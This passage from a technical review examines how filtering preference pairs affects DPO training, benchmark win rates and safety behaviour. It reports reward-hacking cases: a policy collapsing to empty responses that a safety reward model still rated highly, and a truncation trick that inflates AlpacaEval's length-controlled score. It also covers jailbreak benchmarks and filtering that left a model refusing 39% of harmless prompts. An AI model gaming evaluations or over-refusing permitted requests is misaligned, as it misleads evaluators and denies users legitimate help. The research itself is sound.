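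The result is a more direct problem for Zhang and colleagues' influence scores, which measure how much training on a pair would lower the loss on a validation set. If a lower validation loss often doesn't mean a better model, influence is an unreliable measure of a pair's value. Their filter did improve win rates, but the evidence for that is the final comparisons, not the influence scores.

The settings ranked similarly on the four chat benchmarks that Mahadik and colleagues used, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. But among the seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following, the average correlation never exceeded 0.27. The researchers note that some disagreement is natural because this second group covers very different abilities. The best settings also differed between the two groups. For the 8B model, the best learning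 rate for the second group was ten times the best one for chat.

For every model except the smallest, the two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, ranked the nine combinations almost identically on the combined chat score, with correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6B, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart. Agreement was also weaker on some single benchmarks, such as MT-Bench at 14B, where the correlation was 0.45. The judges may share biases, such as a preference for longer responses, that comparing them can't detect.

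One exception was Llama-3.1-8B, for which AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with each of the other three chat benchmarks, while those three agreed closely with one another. The disagreement did not appear with the smaller Llama models. It matters for the filtering literature because much of the evidence on variants and filters comes from AlpacaEval 2 scores for closely related Llama models. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that the cause is AlpacaEval 2's format, in which the judge gives a single-token verdict without an explanation, but they didn't test this.

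### Choosing pairs during online training

In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses throughout training, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the labelled pairs. Developers must decide which pairs to send to the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing pairs at random with one version of active learning, the practice of choosing the examples that seem most informative.

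Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by how low a probability it assigns to its own responses. From those prompts, it takes the pairs with the widest implicit margin in either direction. Both methods used the same number of labels and updates. The researchers ran three seeds for each combination of task, judge and model, and measured win rates against the SFT model. They also recorded the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check general ability. The table shows five of the 27 combinations. DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver are reward models, and Oh and colleagues regard DeBERTa as a weak judge.

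| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 | 64.3 | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
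| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, with one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model taking 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

In the fourth row, the win rate is almost 98%, but general ability drops by more than five points. Some runs failed completely. In one, a Gemma-2B model trained with the Beaver judge wrote shorter and shorter responses until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Its win rate over the SFT model was still above 70%. Beaver is a safety-focused reward model, so it presumably scored an empty response above a risky one. In another run, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa was asked what naphthalene does and responded by denying that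 an election had been rigged.

Active selection sometimes prevented such failures. In the last row, the large average drop for random selection has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which suggests that only one of the three runs collapsed. But on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, active and random selection both lost more than nine points of accuracy on average for Qwen3-1.7B and for Gemma-2B.

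Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also assume that labels are cheap when they compare costs. If each label required a qualified person's time, three extra minutes of computing could be worth it, provided that selection reduced the number of labels needed.

Their result is only weak evidence about filters that remove wrong labels or weak responses, because active selection happens before any labels exist. It is evidence against the idea that a policy's own uncertainty and margins identify the most useful pairs. When the policy generates the responses itself, even random pairs seem to produce most of the possible improvement. Deng and colleagues also found this with a random tenth of their on-policy data. BeeS did improve on ordinary training over repeated rounds, but it uses the labels and a separate reward model.

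Extra information of this kind may explain another favourable result. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, train models to write in the style of a particular user. They score each candidate response with an external measure $q$, such as its overlap with reference text, and estimate how much a DPO step on a pair would raise the policy's expected score:

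$$\delta \approx C\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(w_c\,q_c - w_r\,q_r\big)$$

Here $w$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's, and $C$ is a constant. The formula assumes that the gradients of the two responses are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. At the start of training, when both $w$ terms are 1, it favours the pairs with the widest gap in external scores. Jin and colleagues report consistent gains over standard DPO and its variants. But their method selects pairs using the same external score it is meant to raise, so a higher score is weaker evidence of better writing than a user's judgement would be.

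## What a gain in win rate shows

Even when a win rate is not used to choose the preference pairs, it depends on the opposing model, the judge and the test prompts as well as on the trained model. Filtering studies differ in all of these, so a 10-point gain in one paper may be a smaller improvement than a 4-point gain in another.

### Four kinds of opponent

Deng and colleagues use the same 805 questions with two baselines. They compare their 8-billion-parameter models with GPT-4 Turbo, which is much stronger, and their 3-billion-parameter model with the older Text-Davinci-003, a baseline they say better shows how much the model improved. Zhang and colleagues compare each model with its own SFT version, and Yeh and Li compare each model with the same model trained on uncleaned data.

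If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and filtering adds 0.5 to the reward of a model's typical response, the measured gain depends on how often the unfiltered model already wins. The win rates in the second column are illustrative.

| Opponent | Unfiltered model wins (%) | Filtered model wins (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger model | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Old, weak model | 90 | 93.7 | 3.7 |
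| The model's own SFT version | 75 | 83.2 | 8.2 |
| Same model, unfiltered data | 50 | 62.2 | 12.2 |

Converting each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, removes this distortion. Deng and colleagues report a rise from 81.0% to 91.7% against Text-Davinci-003, which is a gain of 0.95 in log-odds. Gao and colleagues report a rise from 12.5% to 28.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, which is a gain of 1.05. The two gains are about the same size in log-odds, although one is 10.7 percentage points and the other is 16.4.

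The conversion assumes that a single number describes each model's strength against every opponent. This assumption fails if, for example, a model that gives detailed responses easily beats a terse model but has no advantage over a thorough one.

The meaning of a win rate also depends on the opponent. A high win rate against the SFT model shows that preference training worked, but filtering may have contributed nothing. Comparing against a model trained on the unfiltered data tests the filter directly, but the result depends on how well that model's one training run went. On each dataset, Yeh and Li compare all 13 cleaning methods with the same model trained on uncleaned data, so a bad run for that model would make all 13 look better than they are.

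Sometimes it is unclear which opponent a win rate was measured against. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* describes the opponent once as AlpacaEval 2's default baseline and once as the model trained on the full dataset. It can't be the full-data model, because that model scores about 18%, and a model compared with itself would score 50%.

### How length control works

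For the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, Δ is its response length minus the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge reacts to length. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

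For example, if θ is −1, φ is 0.8 and every response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Without the difficulty term, the raw win rate is σ(−0.39), about 40%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(−1), about 27%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the public leaderboard, the correction lowered the scores of several open models trained on preferences. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose responses were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

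The correction can be exploited. A developer could cut every response to a few characters, except those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They now penalise large values of the length coefficient φ, which lowers the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

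### What length control leaves uncorrected

Asking for more detail still raises the corrected score, from 25.3% to 30.3% for Claude 2.1 and from 30.2% to 33.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. These gains came from adding one sentence to the prompt, and they are about as large as many that papers attribute to filtering. A filter that only makes a model give more detail could have the same effect. Some of that detail may be useful, but the score can't distinguish it from padding.

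The method also depends on variation in length. If a model's responses are always longer than the baseline's by a similar amount, the tanh term is nearly constant, and the regression can hardly distinguish it from θ. The penalty on φ then tends to make the effect of length count as model quality. Conversely, if a model writes more only where a question needs it, the correction may remove some real quality.

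The standard score corrects only for length, so other biases remain, such as a bias toward answers that contain lists. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms to the regression to correct for these. They also note that AlpacaEval's instructions are relatively simple and all in English.

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence that the correction works is its 0.98 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena. The improvement from 0.94 has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be chance. The correlation also comes from ranking 38 different models, which is easier than telling apart two versions of one model trained on different subsets of the same data. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, since they acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features rather than factuality.

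### Judges and the filters that resemble them

Language models may favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare four models with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
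| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Self-preference seems modest. Claude gives itself a slightly higher score than GPT-4 Turbo gives it, but still rates GPT-4 Turbo's responses higher than its own. All three judges rank the four models in the same order, but the gaps between models vary considerably by judge. Mistral Large leads the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 7.7 with Claude and 11.2 with Mistral Large itself. The order of two models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

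In studies that train on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the labels, and a later version of GPT-4 usually judges the results. A filter that removes pairs contradicting the general pattern of the labels trains the model more consistently towards responses that GPT-4 rates highly. The win rate should then rise whether or not people agree with GPT-4's ratings.

A reward model used as a filter can create the same problem. Suppose its score is the sum of real quality and an unrelated bonus for a cheerful tone, and the two vary equally. Responses that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point better in quality and 1 point more cheerful. If training passes both gains on to the model, a judge with the same bias will measure an improvement of 2 points, instead of the 1 point that a judge without it would measure.

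Yeh and Li's benchmark provides a rough test of how much it matters when the same model filters the data and judges the results. GPT-4o is the judge and also one of the filters, with the same scoring prompt for both. Even so, removing the pairs it rejects gives win-tie rates of only 49% on HH and 47% on HelpSteer2, compared with 70.5% and 75% for the committee's majority vote. GPT-4o's filter beats the committee only on UltraFeedback, by 2.5 points.

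The other test compares the reward models that score the results. QRM-Llama, which belongs to the same series as a member of the committee, ranks majority-vote removal first on two of the four datasets. OffsetBias, whose series isn't on the committee, ranks it first on all four. If resemblance to a committee member raised the scores much, QRM-Llama should have ranked it first more often than OffsetBias did. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because reward models from different developers can share biases.

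Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 HH prompts. They describe the agreement as high but give no figure.

### Sampling error on 805 prompts

If each prompt gives a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{805}} \approx 0.015$$

If each comparison is counted as a plain win or loss, a win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 28%. The true error is a little smaller because the judge returns a probability instead.

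Now suppose a second model scores 28%. If the two models had answered separate sets of 805 prompts, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 2.2 points. But they answer the same prompts, and they tend to win on the same ones. Suppose both win on 17% of the prompts, only the first on 8% and only the second on 11%. The prompts on which they have the same result cancel out, which leaves:

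$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08 + 0.11 - 0.03^2}{805}} \approx 0.015$$

The same 3-point lead is now twice its standard error, so it is borderline statistically significant. Researchers need the verdict on every prompt, not just the two averages, to calculate this standard error.

Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of each method differed by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error of the difference would grow from 1.5 to 2.6 points. Adding test prompts could not bring it below 2.1 points, but three runs per method would reduce it to about 2.0.

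Choosing a setting by its score on the test prompts also biases that score upward. If four cut-offs are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when all four are tested on the same prompts, because their errors are then partly correlated.

### How four filtering studies scored their models

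The table gives each filtered model's gain over training on the full dataset with ordinary DPO. For Yeh and Li, it gives the win-tie rate of majority-vote removal instead.

| Study | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain | Reference baseline | Judge | Runs per score | Random subset of equal size | Cut-off chosen on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 9.8 to 16.4 | 6.7 to 12.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Not stated | No | Yes, with another judge |
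| Deng and colleagues, 8B models | 3.6 to 4.0 | 1.4 to 4.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | One | Yes | No, fixed at 10% |
| Qi, Xu and Jin | 0.2 to 2.7 | 0.0 to 2.4 | Unclear, probably GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Not stated | Yes | No, explored on RewardBench |
| Yeh and Li | Win-tie rate of 65% to 77% | None | Same model, uncleaned data | GPT-4o | Not stated | No | No cut-off needed for the vote |

Gao and colleagues have something close to a random control. Their ordinary DPO run takes the pairs in random order, so halfway through, it has trained on a random half of the data. This is not quite the same as a complete run on half the pairs, because the learning rate schedule has not finished by then.

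For some of their other methods, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result, which favours those methods slightly. In their publication checklist, they answer "Yes" to the question about error bars or significance tests, citing their use of several reward models. Using several reward models tests whether the result depends on the scorer, but not whether it would recur in another training run.

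### Which gains survive

The clearest result is that well-chosen pairs beat random ones on UltraFeedback's original responses. With the Llama-3-8B Base model, Deng and colleagues' subset beats a random tenth of the data by 7.2 points in length-controlled win rate. The standard error of that difference is at most 1.8 points from sampling alone, or 2.8 if each training run also varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

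Their gain over the full dataset is less certain, because it is only 2.2 points in the same setting and could be chance. However, their subsets beat the full dataset on the length-controlled measure in all nine of their comparisons using ordinary DPO with 7B to 14B models, counting only the last round of iterative training, by an average of 3.5 points. These comparisons are not independent, since they share test prompts and often training data, but luck alone probably doesn't explain the results.

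RIP, Yu and colleagues' filter for weak prompts, raises the length-controlled win rate by 9.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gain of nearly four standard errors. Morimura and colleagues' gains, averaged over three runs, are also reliable.

Gao and colleagues' gains in length-controlled win rate are three to six standard errors, too large for sampling or the choice of cut-off to explain. Their comparison is weaker because it relies on borrowed DPO scores, and Pang and colleagues found no length-controlled gain in their rerun on Llama-3-8B. The training set-up clearly matters too. When Gao and colleagues used LoRA instead of training all the weights, Selective DPO's raw win rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 25.3% to 18.3%, below both SimPO and WPO. That 7-point drop equals most of the 9.8-point gain they report over DPO.

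Qi, Xu and Jin's gain over training on the full dataset averages 0.9 points of length-controlled win rate across their four datasets, well within the error. Training on a random tenth of the pairs averages only 0.2 points below training on the full dataset.

The evidence for Yeh and Li's majority vote is strongest on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, where it helped every base model and all three scoring models gave higher scores to the Llama-3-8B trained on cleaned data. The win-tie rates still exaggerate the benefit because they count ties as wins. If 30% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF were ties, counting each as half a win would lower the rate from 77% to 62%.

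## What filtering does to safety behaviour

A model can win more comparisons on ordinary questions while becoming more likely to help with harmful requests. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard would barely reflect this change because both benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary questions. Yeh and Li's cleaning raised the average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, but an average reward doesn't show what share of harmful requests a model refuses. Some researchers measure that share directly as a refusal rate, while others report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise the request to get past a model's safety training.

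### Training on refusals can reduce refusals

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

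The paper's smallest example uses one-word answers to a single prompt, which asks the model whether it would make a certain statement. DPO trains OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". In the largest drop, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which mean the same as the chosen answer.

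The cause is how the model scores possible next tokens. It represents its internal state as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and each token has its own list. A token's score rises when the hidden embedding moves in the direction of that token's list. DPO moves the embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose each list has only one number, which runs from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is −1 − (−2), or +1, so training moves the embedding in the affirmative direction. Each unit of movement changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the same thing can happen when two responses share most of their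 meaning, because the shared part cancels and the remaining difference may point in almost any direction.

### Filtering out similar pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

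A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. Because the sums grow with length, pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score high. The version used for filtering therefore replaces each sum with an average, so two responses with the same average embedding score zero, and two with perpendicular averages score well below zero. The score depends on the model, but computing it takes only one forward pass over the dataset.

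"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tested the unnormalised CHES score, which measures how similar a model's hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses are. It ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring group and fell further as the scores increased. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict this fall.

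The safety experiment used unsafe prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge marked refusals as better than non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a small reward model picked the chosen one. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. After one pass of DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts had fallen sharply, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts:

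| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates instead. Razin and colleagues compared this with keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, much as CPO adds one to its own preference loss. The SFT term also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates by more, even though the researchers had tuned the term's weight for the highest refusal rate. One plausible reason is that filtering removes the pairs in which DPO trains the model away from a refusal very similar to the chosen one, whereas the SFT term trains the model towards the chosen refusal but leaves those pairs in the data.

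The filtered run used only 5% of about 370 training pairs, or 18. That is less than one batch of 32, which implies a single update, compared with about 12 for the full data. There was no control run on 18 random pairs, so part of the benefit could come from stopping early. Two other results support the similarity explanation. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Displacement did not occur in a run that paired human-labelled refusals with human-labelled non-refusals, although that run also used a learning rate five times lower.

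Pairs with similar responses are common whenever developers train an already safe model on its own text. Razin and colleagues don't expect displacement to be harmful in every setting, since DPO has often improved general instruction-following. They leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction-following.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A model can also learn the wrong thing from pairs whose responses differ strongly. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing only where the responses came from. They gave each model 100 harmful prompts. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of every response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A separate keyword measure counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock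 refusal phrases. The table shows attack success rates, with the last two columns averaged over all six models.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average, GPT-4o | Average, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 64% | 68% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 56% | 66% | 54% | 77% |
| Larger open model's response over the model's own | 50% | 68% | 55% | 85% |
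| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 26% | 40% | 28% | 63% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30% | 39% | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 41% | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 16% | 29% | 14% | 54% |

Models trained to always prefer GPT-4o's response over their own were much less safe than models trained on their own responses ranked by a reward model. A simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise a style without learning what makes a response safe. Matching the two responses for length lowered one model's attack success rate only from 51% to 49%. Matching them for relevance or removing formatting marks did not lower it, so the researchers could not identify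 the feature responsible.

Unlike the last source, the first three also label the pairs without checking which response is safer, so the model's own response is marked as rejected even if it was already a good refusal. Comparing the 11-model pool with the model's own responses is a fairer test of mixing models, because a reward model ranked both. The gap between them is only 8 points on average. It is in the same direction for all six models under GPT-4o's ratings, but under the keyword measure the 11-model pool is better for five models and level for the sixth. The two measures capture different behaviour, since a response with no refusal phrase can still be harmless, for instance if it is vague or off-topic.

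Mixing responses from different models is probably not harmful in itself. The human-labelled pairs that caused no displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiment came from many models, but their labels depended on whether a response refused. In Wang and colleagues' worst data, the label depended on which model wrote the response. Filters that keep wide-margin or low-loss pairs offer no protection against this, because pairs with such an obvious difference are among the first they would keep.

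### Choosing pairs that point in different directions

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) also uses hidden embeddings, but to look for variety among pairs. It represents each pair by the average embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It finds the main directions in which these differences vary, first in the largest dataset and then in what remains of the others. A pair's features are mostly the squared lengths of its difference along those directions.

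The method adds pairs one at a time, mainly according to how much each enlarges the volume that the selected pairs span. For two pairs of unit strength with similarity $k$, this volume is measured by the determinant:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - k^2$$

A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, while a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99, so near-duplicates add little. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its direction but leaves the squared lengths unchanged, so the method can do little to detect wrong labels.

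Filtering selected 30,000 of the 259,000 pairs in five safety datasets. Attack success below is an average over four benchmarks, and utility is the average of scores on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a test about hateful language.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, utility | Gemma-3-1B, attack success | Gemma-3-1B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
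| Random 30,000 | 18.9 | 54.1 | 30.8 | 43.5 |
| Selected with a reward model | 4.0 | 55.9 | 28.4 | 46.0 |
| DOG-DPO | 3.4 | 57.6 | 22.8 | 47.1 |
| All 259,000 | 2.3 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 45.9 |

For the Llama model, DOG-DPO uses 11.6% of the pairs and achieves most of the safety gain of training on the full dataset. Its safety gain is far larger than random selection's. But it barely beats selection with a reward model, and training on the full dataset is still better on both measures. For the smaller Gemma model, DOG-DPO beats training on the full dataset.

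Variety in the pairs' features seems to matter more than strength. When Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs only by feature strength, attack success on the WildJailbreak benchmark rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. On AutoDAN, which searches automatically for prompts that get past a model's defences, it rose from 2.9% to 21.4%.

### When the annotators prefer unsafe answers

Sometimes the pairs are clear and varied and the labels are accurate, but people preferred the unsafe response. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find such preferences without deciding beforehand what to look for. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, on the differences between the text embeddings of paired responses. They use 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in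 words, and a logistic regression estimates how much that feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
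| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Annotators for HH penalise help with illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters penalise refusals. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that correct refusals of toxic requests lost to responses that often contained unsafe content. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the model on conflicting preferences about refusals.

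A filter that looks for labels that conflict with the rest of a dataset would probably keep these votes, because they follow one of the dataset's strongest patterns. Movva and colleagues instead flipped the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Arena data before and after the flips and tested it on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2% after 1,000 flips. Accuracy on other subjects, including maths and instruction-following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

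In Yeh and Li's benchmark, removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping them, but the filters could only estimate which labels were wrong. In this experiment, the feature shows which way the votes lean, so flipping reverses a bad preference instead of just removing it. However, the experiment tests only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a policy trained with DPO on the flipped data would be. *SAFER* (2025) describes a removal method that scores pairs on 32 safety-related features inside a reward model and discards the lowest-scoring ones.

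The votes also affect model rankings. Flipping the same kind of votes changed the Elo scores of 16 of 30 models on Chatbot Arena by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 can therefore agree closely with Arena's ranking and still be a poor measure of safety.

### Traits that a filter selects by accident

Filtering changes how often each trait appears among the chosen responses. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and in 2,000 of them the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so a scoring model may rate these pairs as easy and place 1,800 of them in the easier half. A filter that keeps that half raises their share from 20% to 36%. The filtered data then put much more weight on refusing, even though no one chose to train a more cautious model.

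Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' filter for easy pairs, may have caused over-refusal when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their safety data. With Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell to zero on AutoDAN, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, but the model also refused 39% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. They report that the selection methods that need less compute, including their own, did not cause over-refusal. Refusal rates on harmful prompts don't measure this problem, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Razin and colleagues trained their models only on unsafe prompts, and the refusal rates they report don't show whether the models also refuse harmless ones.

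Other traits could spread in the same way. HH's annotators punish uncertainty as strongly as they punish help with illegal requests, so a filter that keeps the most predictable pairs could make a model overconfident. In Community Alignment, responses that mention sustainability lose mostly because the subject is irrelevant to the prompt, but a model could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

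Safety and general performance can improve together, or one can improve without the other getting worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both scores rose with DOG-DPO, and flipping Arena's unsafe votes did no measurable harm elsewhere. But TruthfulQA and ToxiGen test usefulness only narrowly, and neither measures whether a model has become worse at answering everyday questions, as happened to the online DPO policy that returned empty responses.

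The choice of where preference pairs come from can also improve truthfulness while making a model less safe. Wang and colleagues ran their general tests on models trained with UltraFeedback prompts, where average scores barely depended on the source of the pairs. But preferring GPT-4o's responses gave higher TruthfulQA scores than ranking the model's own responses for all six models, by 4 to 11 points. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the same choice raised the attack success rate for all six, by 29 to 49 points.
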